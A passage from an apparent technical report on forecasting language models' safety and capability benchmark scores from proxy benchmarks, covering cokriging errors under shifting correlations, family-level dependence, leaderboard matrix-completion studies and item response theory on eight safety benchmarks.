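Guessing the old average for every model, without using the proxy, gives an expected squared error of 1. If $r$ is positive, the proxy beats that guess exactly when $s$ is greater than $r/2$, so it still helps if the correlation falls by less than half.

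The error estimate fails much sooner. For a proxy with a learned correlation of 0.89, the formula gives an error variance of 0.21 whatever happens among the new models:

| True correlation among new models | Calculated error variance | Actual error variance | New models inside the "95%" range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 95% |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 77% |
| 0.445 (break-even) | 0.21 | 1.00 | 63% |
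| 0.40 | 0.21 | 1.08 | 61% |
| 0 | 0.21 | 1.79 | 50% |
| −0.40 | 0.21 | 2.50 | 43% |

The last column assumes normally distributed scores. At a true correlation of 0.70, the prediction is still much better than guessing the average, but the actual error variance is more than twice the calculated one. At 0.40, the actual error variance is five times the calculated one, and the forecaster would do better to ignore the proxy and guess the average.

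The actual error variance exceeds the calculated one by $2r(r - s)$. If the correlation has grown stronger, this difference is negative, so the calculated variance is too large, which is the safer mistake. Marcotte and Allard (2016), in *Half-tapering strategy for conditional simulation with large datasets*, saw the same pattern in kriging when they deliberately weakened the covariances to save computing time. In more than a million simulations, the calculated variance was too small in only a handful of cases, and only slightly.

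Forecasters who estimate covariances from data usually underestimate the prediction variance. Rivera (2026) explains in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* that the calculated variance tends to be too small when the analyst chooses the wrong form of covariance. The underestimate is worse when the sample is small.

The calculation doesn't show whether the correlation has changed, because the residual variance doesn't depend on the new models' scores. Checking whether $s$ still equals $r$ requires running the target test on some of the new models.

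Rivera notes that cross-validation, which checks predictions against held-out data, is more reliable than the formula when the covariance is wrong. But the held-out models have to resemble the new ones. For predictions about a new developer's models, holding out all of one developer's models at a time is a better check than holding out models at random.

A forecaster who expects the correlation to change can also use a smaller weight. If the new correlation is equally likely to be 0.89 or 0.40, the best weight is their average, 0.645. The error variance is then 0.27 if the correlation is 0.89 and 0.90 if it is 0.40, compared with 0.21 and 1.08 for the full weight of 0.89. The forecaster would report the average of 0.27 and 0.90, about 0.58, as the prediction's error variance.

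### When the correlation falls but the rule still works

Correlations also depend on how widely the models differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its public database, but cautions that the range of models strongly affects such figures. Its scores for METR's time-horizon test, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, but models released within a single year may not.

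A narrower range of proxy scores can lower the correlation without making the prediction rule any worse. Suppose the slope stays at 0.89 and the variance around the line stays at 0.21, but the new models' proxy scores spread only 22% as widely as before. The correlation drops to 0.40, as in the bad case above, but the error variance is still 0.21 instead of 1.08. The rule still predicts the new models' average score correctly, but it barely distinguishes one model from another.

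When variances can change, the break-even rule applies to slopes, so the proxy helps if the true slope is more than half the learned one. If a study publishes only correlations for two groups of models, a forecaster can't tell whether the slope changed. The forecaster also needs the standard deviations or, better still, the scores themselves.

### Several proxies

With several proxies, the correlations between the proxies can change too. If $w$ is the row of learned weights, $w_*$ the row that would be best for the new models, and the $R$ tables hold the new models' correlations, then

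$$1 - 2wR_{AT} + wR_{AA}w^{\top} = \left(1 - R_{TA}R_{AA}^{-1}R_{AT}\right) + (w - w_*)\,R_{AA}\,(w - w_*)^{\top}.$$

A changed correlation can cause large errors when proxies overlap heavily, because cokriging may give them large weights of opposite sign. Suppose two proxies have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and correlations of 0.80 and 0.60 with the target. Their weights are 2.36 and −1.64, and the calculated error variance is only 0.10. If the correlation between the proxies then falls to 0.80, the actual error variance with the same weights rises to 1.26, even though neither proxy's correlation with the target has changed.

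The forecaster can at least detect this kind of change if a developer has run both proxies on a number of new models, by checking whether the two sets of scores still move together. Low-rank matrices and smaller weights also help, because they prevent a prediction from depending on a small difference between two nearly identical benchmarks.

### A shift in the average

A prediction can also fail while the correlation stays the same. Let the new models' mean be $d_T$ on the target and $d_A$ on the proxy, both in the old standard deviations. The average error is then $d_T - r d_A$, and the expected squared error becomes

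$$1 - 2rs + r^2 + (d_T - r d_A)^2.$$

With $r$ and $s$ both at 0.89, the effect depends on whether the two means move together:

| Shift in target mean | Shift in proxy mean | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| +1 | +1 | 0.22 |
| 0 | +1 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.21 |
| −1 | +1 | 3.78 |

General progress that raises scores on both benchmarks barely reduces the prediction's accuracy. If a family scores one standard deviation lower on the target alone, the prediction error rises slightly more than it does when the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.40. Predicting from the proxy is still more accurate than guessing the old average, which now has an error of 2, but the calculated variance of 0.21 is far too low.

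A developer could raise models' proxy scores by training for the proxy, without changing the models' behaviour on the target. A rise of one standard deviation makes the prediction no more accurate than one made without the proxy, however strong the correlation was. The error is far larger if the same training also worsens behaviour on the target.

Shifts of this size do occur. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several tests on the same 18 models, including InjecAgent, which measures how well an AI agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Meta's three Llama models scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on InjecAgent, about three standard deviations below the average of the other fifteen. General knowledge doesn't explain the gap. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4.1 nano all scored about 50% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions,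 but their InjecAgent scores were 0.31, 0.92 and 0.94. A forecaster with no data on Llama models would have predicted far too high a score for all three.

Capability scores show a milder version of this. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the second principal component mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. Models that score high on it do well on agent tasks and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The component is only borderline distinguishable from noise, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. A forecaster who used mathematics scores to predict Claude's agent scores would probably underestimate them.

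An offset shared by a family doesn't show up in correlations inside the family, because adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. It does show up in the prediction error of a tested relative. In the example with an offset of one standard deviation, subtracting that error from the new prediction lowers the error variance from 1.21 to about 0.42, if the rest of the two models' errors are independent. A family kernel in the LMC makes this kind of correction automatically, as in the earlier example with two scales.

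### How well a few models fix a correlation

The learned correlation may be wrong even if nothing has changed, because it comes from a limited number of models. The standard interval for a correlation $r$ uses the quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which is roughly normal with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ independent models. For 18 models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for this quantity is 0.549 plus or minus 0.506, which converts to correlations from 0.04 to 0.78.

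The break-even point for a learned correlation of 0.5 is 0.25, well inside that interval. If the true correlation were 0.25, an observed correlation of 0.5 or more would appear in about one in eight studies of this size. A forecaster would need well over 200 independent models to narrow the interval to about 0.1 on either side.

Few collections have that many independent models, because models from one family resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same mistakes if they share a developer or base architecture. The overlap is also larger among more accurate models, so the best models from different developers may be less independent than they look.

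Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured how closely models resemble each other within 12 families on a public leaderboard. They calculated how strongly two models' total scores would rise and fall together if the test used a different sample of questions. Average correlations within families ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, compared with 0.50 between developers. They also considered a developer who privately tests 27 variants of a model and submits the best. This inflates the result about as much as 5 to 19 independent attempts would, depending on how similar the variants are. That range applies to picking the best variant and not directly to estimating a correlation, but in both cases similar models add less information than the same number of independent models would.

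A rough calculation shows the size of the effect on a correlation. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and relatives' scores have correlations of $\rho_A$ on the proxy and $\rho_T$ on the target, the effective number of models is about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho_A \rho_T}.$$

This is exact only when the two benchmarks are unrelated, but it is a useful guide for moderate correlations. Eighteen models in six families of three, with both values at 0.7, count as about nine independent models. The interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 then runs from −0.25 to 0.87, so even the sign is uncertain.

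Researchers can account for similarities within model families by resampling whole families instead of single models, as Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* for 53 models from 31 families. Wang and colleagues resampled developers. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between two tests of compliance with harmful requests. Their interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, whereas the standard formula would give about 0.4 to 0.9. A correlation based on still fewer models can disappear when more are added, as one of −0.64 across seven models did when they extended the comparison to 18.

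### A correlation that changed sign

Sampling error can't explain every difference in correlation between groups of models. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models' scores on six capability benchmarks. These include MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries. The rank correlation between MATH and MuSR was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.635 in a group of 188 of them, with a 95% interval from −0.714 to −0.540.

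Suppose a forecaster had learned the correlation of +0.5 and used MATH to predict MuSR for the 188. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, the calculated error variance would be 0.75, but the actual one would be about 1.89, which is much worse than guessing the average.

Model size is a plausible cause of the reversal. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor behind scores on this leaderboard appears to be a proxy for size. Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so a table that mixes small and large ones will show positive correlations even between benchmarks with little else in common. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to the different mix of sizes in the two groups.

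The paper's figures suggest that model size accounts for part of the positive correlation in the full table but not for the negative one in the small group. Among the 3,502 models with known sizes, the correlation after controlling for size was lower but still positive, at +0.32. Among the 188 models in the small group, controlling for size changed the correlation only from −0.635 to −0.625. The correlation was also positive in all seven larger subgroups the paper checked, which included groups of similar size and the Llama and Qwen families.

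The way models entered the small group is a more likely cause. The group contains the models with public scores on each benchmark's subtasks, and well-known models are over-represented. If models become well known by excelling in at least one area, the group will include models that are strong at math and models that are strong at reading stories, but few that are weak at both. That alone can produce a negative correlation. Sha and Zhao suggest selection or differences in training as possible reasons, but they did not test either.

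The reversal shows that a correlation calculated from thousands of models can have the wrong sign for a particular group of them. The models that regulators care about are also a selected group, and mostly well known. The reversal isn't evidence that training a model on mathematics makes it worse at reasoning about stories, or that a correlation changed over time, and neither benchmark measures safety.

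Correlations between other pairs of benchmarks were much more stable. BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, had a correlation of 0.96, which stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups. Even if the correlation fell to 0.88, a forecaster who had learned 0.96 would have an actual error variance of about 0.23, three times the calculated 0.08 but still far better than guessing.

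### From a wrong error to a wrong decision

Suppose a regulator allows a model to fail at most 10% of the items on a safety test, and cokriging predicts a failure rate of 6%. If the prediction has a standard error of 4 points, the limit is one standard error above the prediction. With normally distributed errors, the model has a 16% chance of exceeding the limit.

If the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.40, the actual error variance rises from 0.21 to 1.08, and the standard error rises from about 4 points to about 9. The limit is then less than half a standard error from the prediction, and the chance of exceeding it is 33%. The forecaster still predicts 6% and believes the risk is 16%.

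The normal distribution is a crude choice here because the error is so large that a quarter of the probability falls on failure rates below zero. A gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which is skewed and excludes negative rates, gives chances of 15% and 20%. The increase is smaller, but the regulator would still be relying on the wrong figure.

Both versions also assume that the true failure rate is as likely to be better than predicted as worse. This assumption is too favorable to a model that looks unusually safe. When a correlation weakens, a good proxy score is weaker evidence of a good target result, so the true result tends to lie closer to the average than the forecaster expects. If the average failure rate is 15%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points across models, a model with a predicted rate of 6% would have an expected rate of about 11% and about a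 55% chance of exceeding the limit.

A regulator could require a safety margin that keeps the chance of exceeding the limit to 5%. Under the normal distribution, with an error of 4 points, the predicted rate would have to be 3.4% or lower. With an error of 9 points, it would have to be below zero, so no prediction could be low enough to approve the model and someone would have to run the test.

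## Predicting missing capability scores from public score tables

The best evidence on how large prediction errors are in practice comes from capability benchmarks, because leaderboards publish scores for hundreds or thousands of models. Two studies from 2026 measured these errors by hiding known scores and predicting them.

### Cokriging on eleven score matrices

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, tested what is essentially simple cokriging, in which a new model is run on a few selected benchmarks and $R_{TA}R_{AA}^{-1}z_A$ predicts its scores on the rest. The main change is that Smola adds a small ridge term, 0.01, to each diagonal entry of $R_{AA}$ before inverting it. This has the same effect as assuming a little noise in every proxy, and it limits the large weights of opposite sign that overlapping proxies can receive. In the earlier example of two proxies with a correlation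 of 0.95, it shrinks the weights from 2.36 and −1.64 to 2.02 and −1.31.

Smola measures accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared differences between the hidden scores and the earlier models' average. An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing that average. If the estimated correlations are exactly right, $R^2$ should equal 1 minus the average residual variance.

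The largest of the eleven score matrices contains the results of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Another covers 263 text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, on 56 tasks from the MTEB collection. A third pools nine leaderboards, and a fourth is an early version of the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built. The other seven come from Epoch AI, the HELM and Open LLM leaderboards, and a later copy of MTEB. Several matrices share models or benchmarks, so the eleven are not independent tests.

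Smola held out a tenth of the models at a time and estimated the correlations from the rest. For matrices with many gaps, this used an iterative method that fills each gap with its expected value, allows for the uncertainty of that value, re-estimates the correlations and repeats until they settle. The results for the four main matrices were:

| Score matrix | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | $R^2$ with 1 chosen benchmark | With 5 | With 10 | With 5 random ones |
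|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.860 | 0.919 | 0.945 | 0.890 |
| MTEB | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.659 | 0.767 | 0.826 | 0.744 |
| Nine leaderboards pooled | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.317 | 0.614 | 0.661 | 0.563 |
| Early BenchPress table | 83 × 49 | 34% | −0.033 | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.120 |

On the other seven matrices, five chosen benchmarks gave an $R^2$ between 0.475 and 0.844. The method clearly works on MMLU, where an $R^2$ of 0.919 means a typical error of about 28% of the standard deviation across models. But the MMLU subjects are parts of one exam with one format, so this is an easy case. Predicting scores on the pooled leaderboards is closer to predicting an unrelated test, and the typical error there is 62% of the standard deviation.

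### Choosing which benchmarks to run

Smola compares four ways to choose the proxies. The first, explained variance, adds up the share of each benchmark's variance that a regression on the chosen benchmarks would explain. The second, facility location, adds up each benchmark's correlation with its best single proxy, counting negative correlations as zero. The other two come from work on where to place sensors. Entropy measures the joint uncertainty of the chosen scores, and mutual information measures how much knowing those scores reduces uncertainty about the rest.

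Suppose a suite has three nearly identical chemistry tests, two tests that correlate weakly with them, a slightly noisy average of those two, and one test that correlates with nothing. Explained variance and facility location both choose a chemistry test and then the average, which together cover almost the whole suite. Entropy chooses the unrelated test second because the first choice predicts it least well, but that test can't help predict any other. Mutual information chooses the average first because the other tests jointly predict it best.

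A benchmark that others predict well isn't necessarily a good predictor of them. On the pooled leaderboards, selecting by mutual information usually picked the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. The other benchmarks together explained an estimated 95% of its variance, but it alone predicted them with an $R^2$ of only 0.17. Selecting by explained variance usually picked MMLU's astronomy subject first, which predicted the other benchmarks with an $R^2$ of 0.53.

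Across 32 comparisons, facility location was significantly better than entropy in 15 and significantly better than mutual information in 15, and it was never significantly worse than either. Explained variance beat facility location in six, by at most 0.005. Smola recommends facility location, partly because it is easy to check which proxy covers which benchmark. Adding one benchmark at a time is also guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible facility location total. For sets of three benchmarks, it reached at least 96%.

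Someone predicting a single safety test should change this procedure in two ways. The first is to square the correlations instead of counting negative ones as zero. Counting them as zero did no harm on these matrices, but a safety proxy with a correlation of −0.7 is as informative as one with +0.7. The second is to choose proxies for how well they predict the target test, because a set that covers fifty capability benchmarks may carry little information about another one.

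Smola tested this second point by treating one group of related benchmarks at a time as targets and choosing five proxies from outside the group. On the pooled leaderboards, proxies chosen without considering the group predicted its scores with an $R^2$ of 0.284, the same as randomly chosen proxies. Counting the group's benchmarks as targets when choosing the proxies raised the $R^2$ to 0.367, although the gain was not statistically significant. On MTEB and the second Open LLM Leaderboard, the gains were smaller but significant.

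The number of questions per subject also matters, and in MMLU it ranges from 100 to 1,534. When the selection was limited to 1% of all the questions, choosing subjects by value per question gave an $R^2$ of 0.836. Ignoring length gave 0.373, because a few long subjects used up the limit.

### Too few models to estimate the correlations

Smola calls the early BenchPress table "estimation-limited" because too few models have scores on both benchmarks in a pair to estimate the correlations well. If the gaps were random, each of the table's 1,176 benchmark pairs would have about nine models in common, too few to determine even the sign of a moderate correlation.

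The cokriging formula does not reveal this problem. For five benchmarks chosen by explained variance, the estimated correlations implied an $R^2$ of 0.756 on this table, but the actual $R^2$ was −0.085. Part of the gap arose because the held-out models lacked some of the five scores, but most of it came from wrong correlations. On MMLU, the implied and actual $R^2$ were 0.921 and 0.920.

Smola also tested how many models are needed to estimate the correlations. With only a tenth of the models, the $R^2$ on MMLU barely changed, because more than 500 models remained. On the pooled leaderboards, a tenth is about a dozen models, and the $R^2$ fell from 0.614 to 0.137. A dozen models are probably also too few to estimate a safety benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks well.

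### Later models and new families

Forecasters want to predict the scores of new models, so Smola also split some of the matrices by date, using the earlier models to estimate the correlations and choose the five benchmarks, and the later models to test the predictions.

| Score matrix | Earlier models | Later models | $R^2$ against the earlier average | $R^2$ against the later models' own average |
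|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTEB | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.515 |
| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.371 |
| Epoch AI, split at January 2025 | 119 | 158 | 0.635 | −0.963 |

The first $R^2$ column includes credit for predicting that newer models are better in general. The second removes that credit and measures how well the method distinguishes the newer models from one another. On Epoch AI's data, the squared errors were almost twice those from guessing the later models' average every time. No other way of choosing benchmarks gave a second $R^2$ above zero on that data. A forecaster wouldn't know the average in advance, so the predictions were still useful for estimating roughly how far the field had moved. They were little help in judging which new model was safer or more capable than another.

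Smola also held out whole model families. On MMLU, the average $R^2$ for an unseen family was 0.90, only slightly below the figure for randomly held-out models. This result is inflated if, as is probable, some related models with uninformative names stayed in the fitting data. The average fell from 0.77 to 0.62 on MTEB, where individual developers ranged from 0.32 to 0.87, and from 0.72 to 0.38 on HELM Lite. The correlations between capability benchmarks therefore carry over to new developers to some extent, but a forecaster can't assume that the error measured on familiar families will apply to them.

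### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used their own, even sparser table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Their method, BenchPress, handles the sparsity by assuming that a few numbers per model determine most of its scores.

It first applies the logit transform, $\log(s/(100-s))$, to every percentage score $s$. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so a rise from 90 to 95 counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55. After standardizing each benchmark, it predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

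$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x + (\bar x_m - \bar x) + (\bar x_b - \bar x) + u_m v_b^{\top}.$$

The first three terms are the overall average, the model's general level and the benchmark's general level. In the last term, $u_m$ contains two numbers for the model and $v_b$ two for the benchmark. BenchPress fits them by holding the benchmark numbers fixed and solving for the model numbers by ridge regression, then doing the reverse, and repeating. The vectors $v_b$ play the same role as the low-rank part of a coregionalization matrix. But BenchPress has no counterpart to the benchmark-specific variance $\gamma_q$, which is likely to be needed for a safety test.

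Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two numbers because that gave the smallest errors on hidden scores, and it remained the best choice when they removed the newest 17 models from the fitting data. They also looked at blocks of the table with no gaps, and in one block of 11 models and seven benchmarks, two components explained 91% of the variance. Blocks this small are weak evidence, since a few components will always explain much of the variation among 11 models. In the larger matrices that Smola examined, it took two components to explain 90% of the variance on MMLU, six on MTEB and eight on the pooled leaderboards.

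The first component of the completed BenchPress table tracks general capability, and all 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on it. The second component separates long-context and coding tests from agentic search and competition mathematics.

#### Prediction errors

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. On an August 2026 version of the table with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the error was 4.4 points. On scores from HELM, BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for guessing each benchmark's median. On Every Eval Ever, the figures were 2.9 and 7.0.

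An error of 4.6 points is close to the precision of the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work showing that a model's score can vary by one to three points between runs and by more than five when the testing software changes. They also asked the language model GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from those of the five most similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 with them. The names may have helped it recall published results, so the 3.5-point error may not apply to a test that nobody has run.

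These results seem to conflict with the $R^2$ near zero that Smola found on an early version of the same table, but the studies differ in several ways. BenchPress could use half of a model's scores, whichever benchmarks they came from, while Smola used only scores on the chosen benchmarks, and the held-out models often lacked some of those. BenchPress also estimates far fewer numbers than a full table of correlations. The error measures differ too. A median error ignores the size of the worst misses, which matter more for safety decisions than the typical error, while $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so large misses count heavily. This difference may also explain why the logit transform improved BenchPress's median errors but lowered the $R^2$ of cokriging on three of the four main matrices.

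#### Five chosen proxies

Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the best five benchmarks to run first when a tester has no scores yet. They found GPQA Diamond (science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for a cheaper set.

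Both figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are. The search chose the set using the same table that was used to measure the errors, so the set partly fits that table's quirks. The calculation also counts the five known scores as predictions with zero error, which lowers the median error. These five could make up as much as 16% of all the scores.

The most realistic test covered 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to the 23 to 59 older models, then gave it a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

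Again, the known scores count as zero errors, and here that can lower the median a lot. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores in the table. With ten of them revealed, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real ones, so its reported error of 0.5 points is almost no guide to typical accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 79 scores, still had a median error of 5.7 points after ten were revealed. Among the three models with more than 60 scores, the error with five known scores was between 4.7 and 7.0 points. This range is probably a better indication of what a tester should expect, and it is still accurate enough to be useful for capability benchmarks.

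### How far to trust a single prediction

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also estimate how reliable each prediction is by training a small neural network to predict the size of its error. One input is how much 15 versions of the prediction, made with different methods or settings, differ from each other. The other inputs measure how well the table supports the prediction: how many scores the model and the benchmark have, how widely the benchmark's scores vary, and how strongly the model and the benchmark each correlate with their closest neighbour. They train the network on hidden scores whose true values are known, leaving out the score whose error it is predicting.

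Predictions with lower values of this risk score tended to be more accurate. The median error was 1.8 points among the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk and 3.1 points among the 60% with the lowest risk. Zeng and Papailiopoulos turn the risk score into a trust probability by grouping predictions of similar risk and counting how many fall within a chosen distance of the true value.

To build a 90% interval, the method divides each known error by its risk score, finds the value that 90% of these ratios fall below, and multiplies it by the new prediction's risk score. Unlike the residual variance in cokriging, this interval depends on observed errors, so wrong correlations should make it wider. The intervals are about 27 points wide, so a predicted score of 85% would have a range of about 71.5% to 98.5%, which is too wide for most decisions about whether a model passes a safety threshold.

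The intervals' 90% coverage also depends on new predictions resembling the ones used for calibration, which came from models and benchmarks already in the table. It may not hold for a new developer or a new kind of test. In a separate experiment with 80% intervals, the median width fell from 32 points when five models had known scores on the target benchmark to 23 points when 20 did.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos then tested which data mattered by removing parts of it. Errors rose when they removed benchmarks that correlated strongly with the target, but not when they removed all benchmarks in the target's category. Removing models with very similar score profiles also made predictions worse. Removing all models from the same developer had no clear effect, although one of the two measures came close to their threshold for significance ($p = 0.011$ against 0.01). For capability scores, performance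 on other tests seems to be a better measure of how similar two models are than whether they share a developer, so an LMC for such scores might gain little from a family kernel.

### One safety benchmark among 133

The BenchPress table contains only one benchmark labelled as safety, a score called "Safety" from the OLMES evaluation suite. A few others, such as tests of how often models make false claims and CyberGym, a cybersecurity test for agents, are related to safety but mostly measure abilities.

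Zeng and Papailiopoulos found each benchmark's strongest correlation with any other benchmark. The median was 0.97, but the safety score's strongest correlation was 0.62, the lowest of the 132 benchmarks they could compare. Its best match was HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. A linear fit on HumanEval scores explains about 39% of the variance in the safety score on the transformed scale, and its median error was 5.8 points even on the models used to fit it. The safety score also had one of the five lowest weights on the general capability component.

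The comparison with 0.97 exaggerates the difference, because many of the high correlations rest on very few models. Two unrelated benchmarks with only five models in common have a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, about 7% of the time, so a search through a hundred candidates would find about seven by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a correlation of 0.99 between a test of office work and a test of web search, which they attribute to having only five models, all highly capable. But the safety score had the same advantage of a search through many candidates, and its strongest correlation was still only 0.62.

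A single benchmark can't show whether safety scores in general are hard to predict. The median error of 4.6 points also provides almost no evidence about this, because nearly every benchmark in the table measures capability.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Developers most need safety predictions for models more capable than any before them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos state that BenchPress is not designed to predict a much stronger model's scores from weaker models alone. They suggest that observational scaling laws (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) are better suited to that. This method summarizes each model by a few capability measures and fits a curve from them to the target. On the BenchPress table, even the better version of this method did worse than BenchPress, with a median error of 5.9 points, because it requires a set of benchmarks with scores for nearly every model.

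Predictions improve when the data include recent models. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of their models, the errors were smaller if they fitted the method to the middle third than if they fitted it to the oldest third. A forecaster predicting the first model of a more capable generation has no such recent examples.

Research on shortened benchmarks involves the same problem, but its methods predict a model's full score from its results on a small part of the benchmark rather than from its scores on other benchmarks. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose questions that are strongly related to the total score but only weakly related to one another. They then predict the total with kernel ridge regression, which uses the same formula as kriging. Each earlier model's answers to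 the chosen questions serve as its coordinates, and the kernel measures how similar two models' answers are.

With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, Bowyer and colleagues' method gave smaller errors than the older methods they compared. They choose questions by mutual information, which did poorly as a way to choose whole benchmarks in Smola's study. Unlike that study, they measure each question's mutual information with the score they want to predict. Their method struggled when there were very few earlier models.

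The results of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) are less encouraging for such methods. Smola reports that, in their study, choosing questions at random and fitting a regression beat most of the more elaborate methods, and that those methods got worse when the new models outperformed the old ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite the study as showing that predictions are reliable only for models that perform similarly to those used for fitting.

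If a method picks the 20 questions that best separated earlier models, and a new model answers all of them correctly, the result shows that the new model is better than the old ones but not by how much, because the method has no data from models at that level. The average score on a random sample of questions avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on earlier models. Its error depends only on the number of questions and the new model's own pass rate.

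That safeguard isn't available for a test that nobody has run. If the tester can run even a small random part of it, cokriging can include the result as a noisy proxy. Smola did this with samples of questions from 62 benchmarks. Once the limit reached 800 questions per model, spreading the questions over all the benchmarks was less accurate than running a few well-chosen benchmarks in full. But Smola was trying to predict all 62 scores, and a tester who cares about one safety benchmark could draw the whole sample from it. A large gap between the sample's result and the prediction from the other proxies would be a sign that the old correlations no longer hold.

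## Eight safety benchmarks on 192 models

The BenchPress table had only one benchmark labelled as safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 language models to learn what the benchmarks measure and whether shorter versions would be enough. They did not report predictions of one whole benchmark from the others, but the correlations they found between benchmarks show roughly how accurate such predictions could be.

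### Item response theory

Examiners use item response theory (IRT) to score tests such as the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions. It estimates a hidden ability for each test-taker together with the properties of each question. In this study the AI models are the test-takers, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The two-parameter version gives the probability that model $m$ responds safely to item $j$ as

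$$P(x_{mj} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a safe response is as likely as an unsafe one, and the discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply the probability of a safe response rises around that point. A model one unit above an item's difficulty responds safely 88% of the time if the discrimination is 2, but 62% if it is 0.5.

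Human exams usually have thousands of test-takers, but here there are far more items than models. An item that splits the models perfectly by chance would get an infinite discrimination estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added prior distributions that pull extreme values back. To check the result, they fitted the method separately to two halves of the models and looked at the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half. Those items kept 68% of their discrimination in the other half with the priors, compared with only 28% without them.

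However, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that the faster fitting methods can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few AI models or their abilities are not normally distributed.

### The benchmarks and the models

The suite had 5,255 items, of which 5,067 remained after the authors removed those without valid scores or without any variation between models.

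| Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring method | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | 520 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge trained for the task | 438 |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests written in unusual styles | AI judge | 676 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 |
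| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | AI judge | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health questions safely | Text matching | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully where falsehoods are common | Similarity to reference answers | 817 |

Of the 192 models, 169 answered all eight benchmarks, and 134 of those also had a valid score on every remaining item. The factor analysis uses only these 134. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate IRT model to each benchmark, which gave every AI model eight ability scores, and then examined how these scores correlate. In cokriging terms, the correlations form the table $R$, and the AI models are treated as independent draws.

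One factor explains 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The three factors are labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The third is less certain than the other two. One version of a standard test for the number of factors gives three, but the version based on principal components gives only two. Statistical models were also fitted directly to the individual items. Two dimensions did best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, but predictions for held-out models kept improving noticeably up to three.

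The 23% of variance outside the three factors matters more to a forecaster than the exact number of factors. A forecaster who knew all three factors perfectly would still have a residual standard deviation of about 0.48 on an average benchmark, roughly the same as when predicting SORRY-Bench from HarmBench alone.

### Which benchmarks predict which

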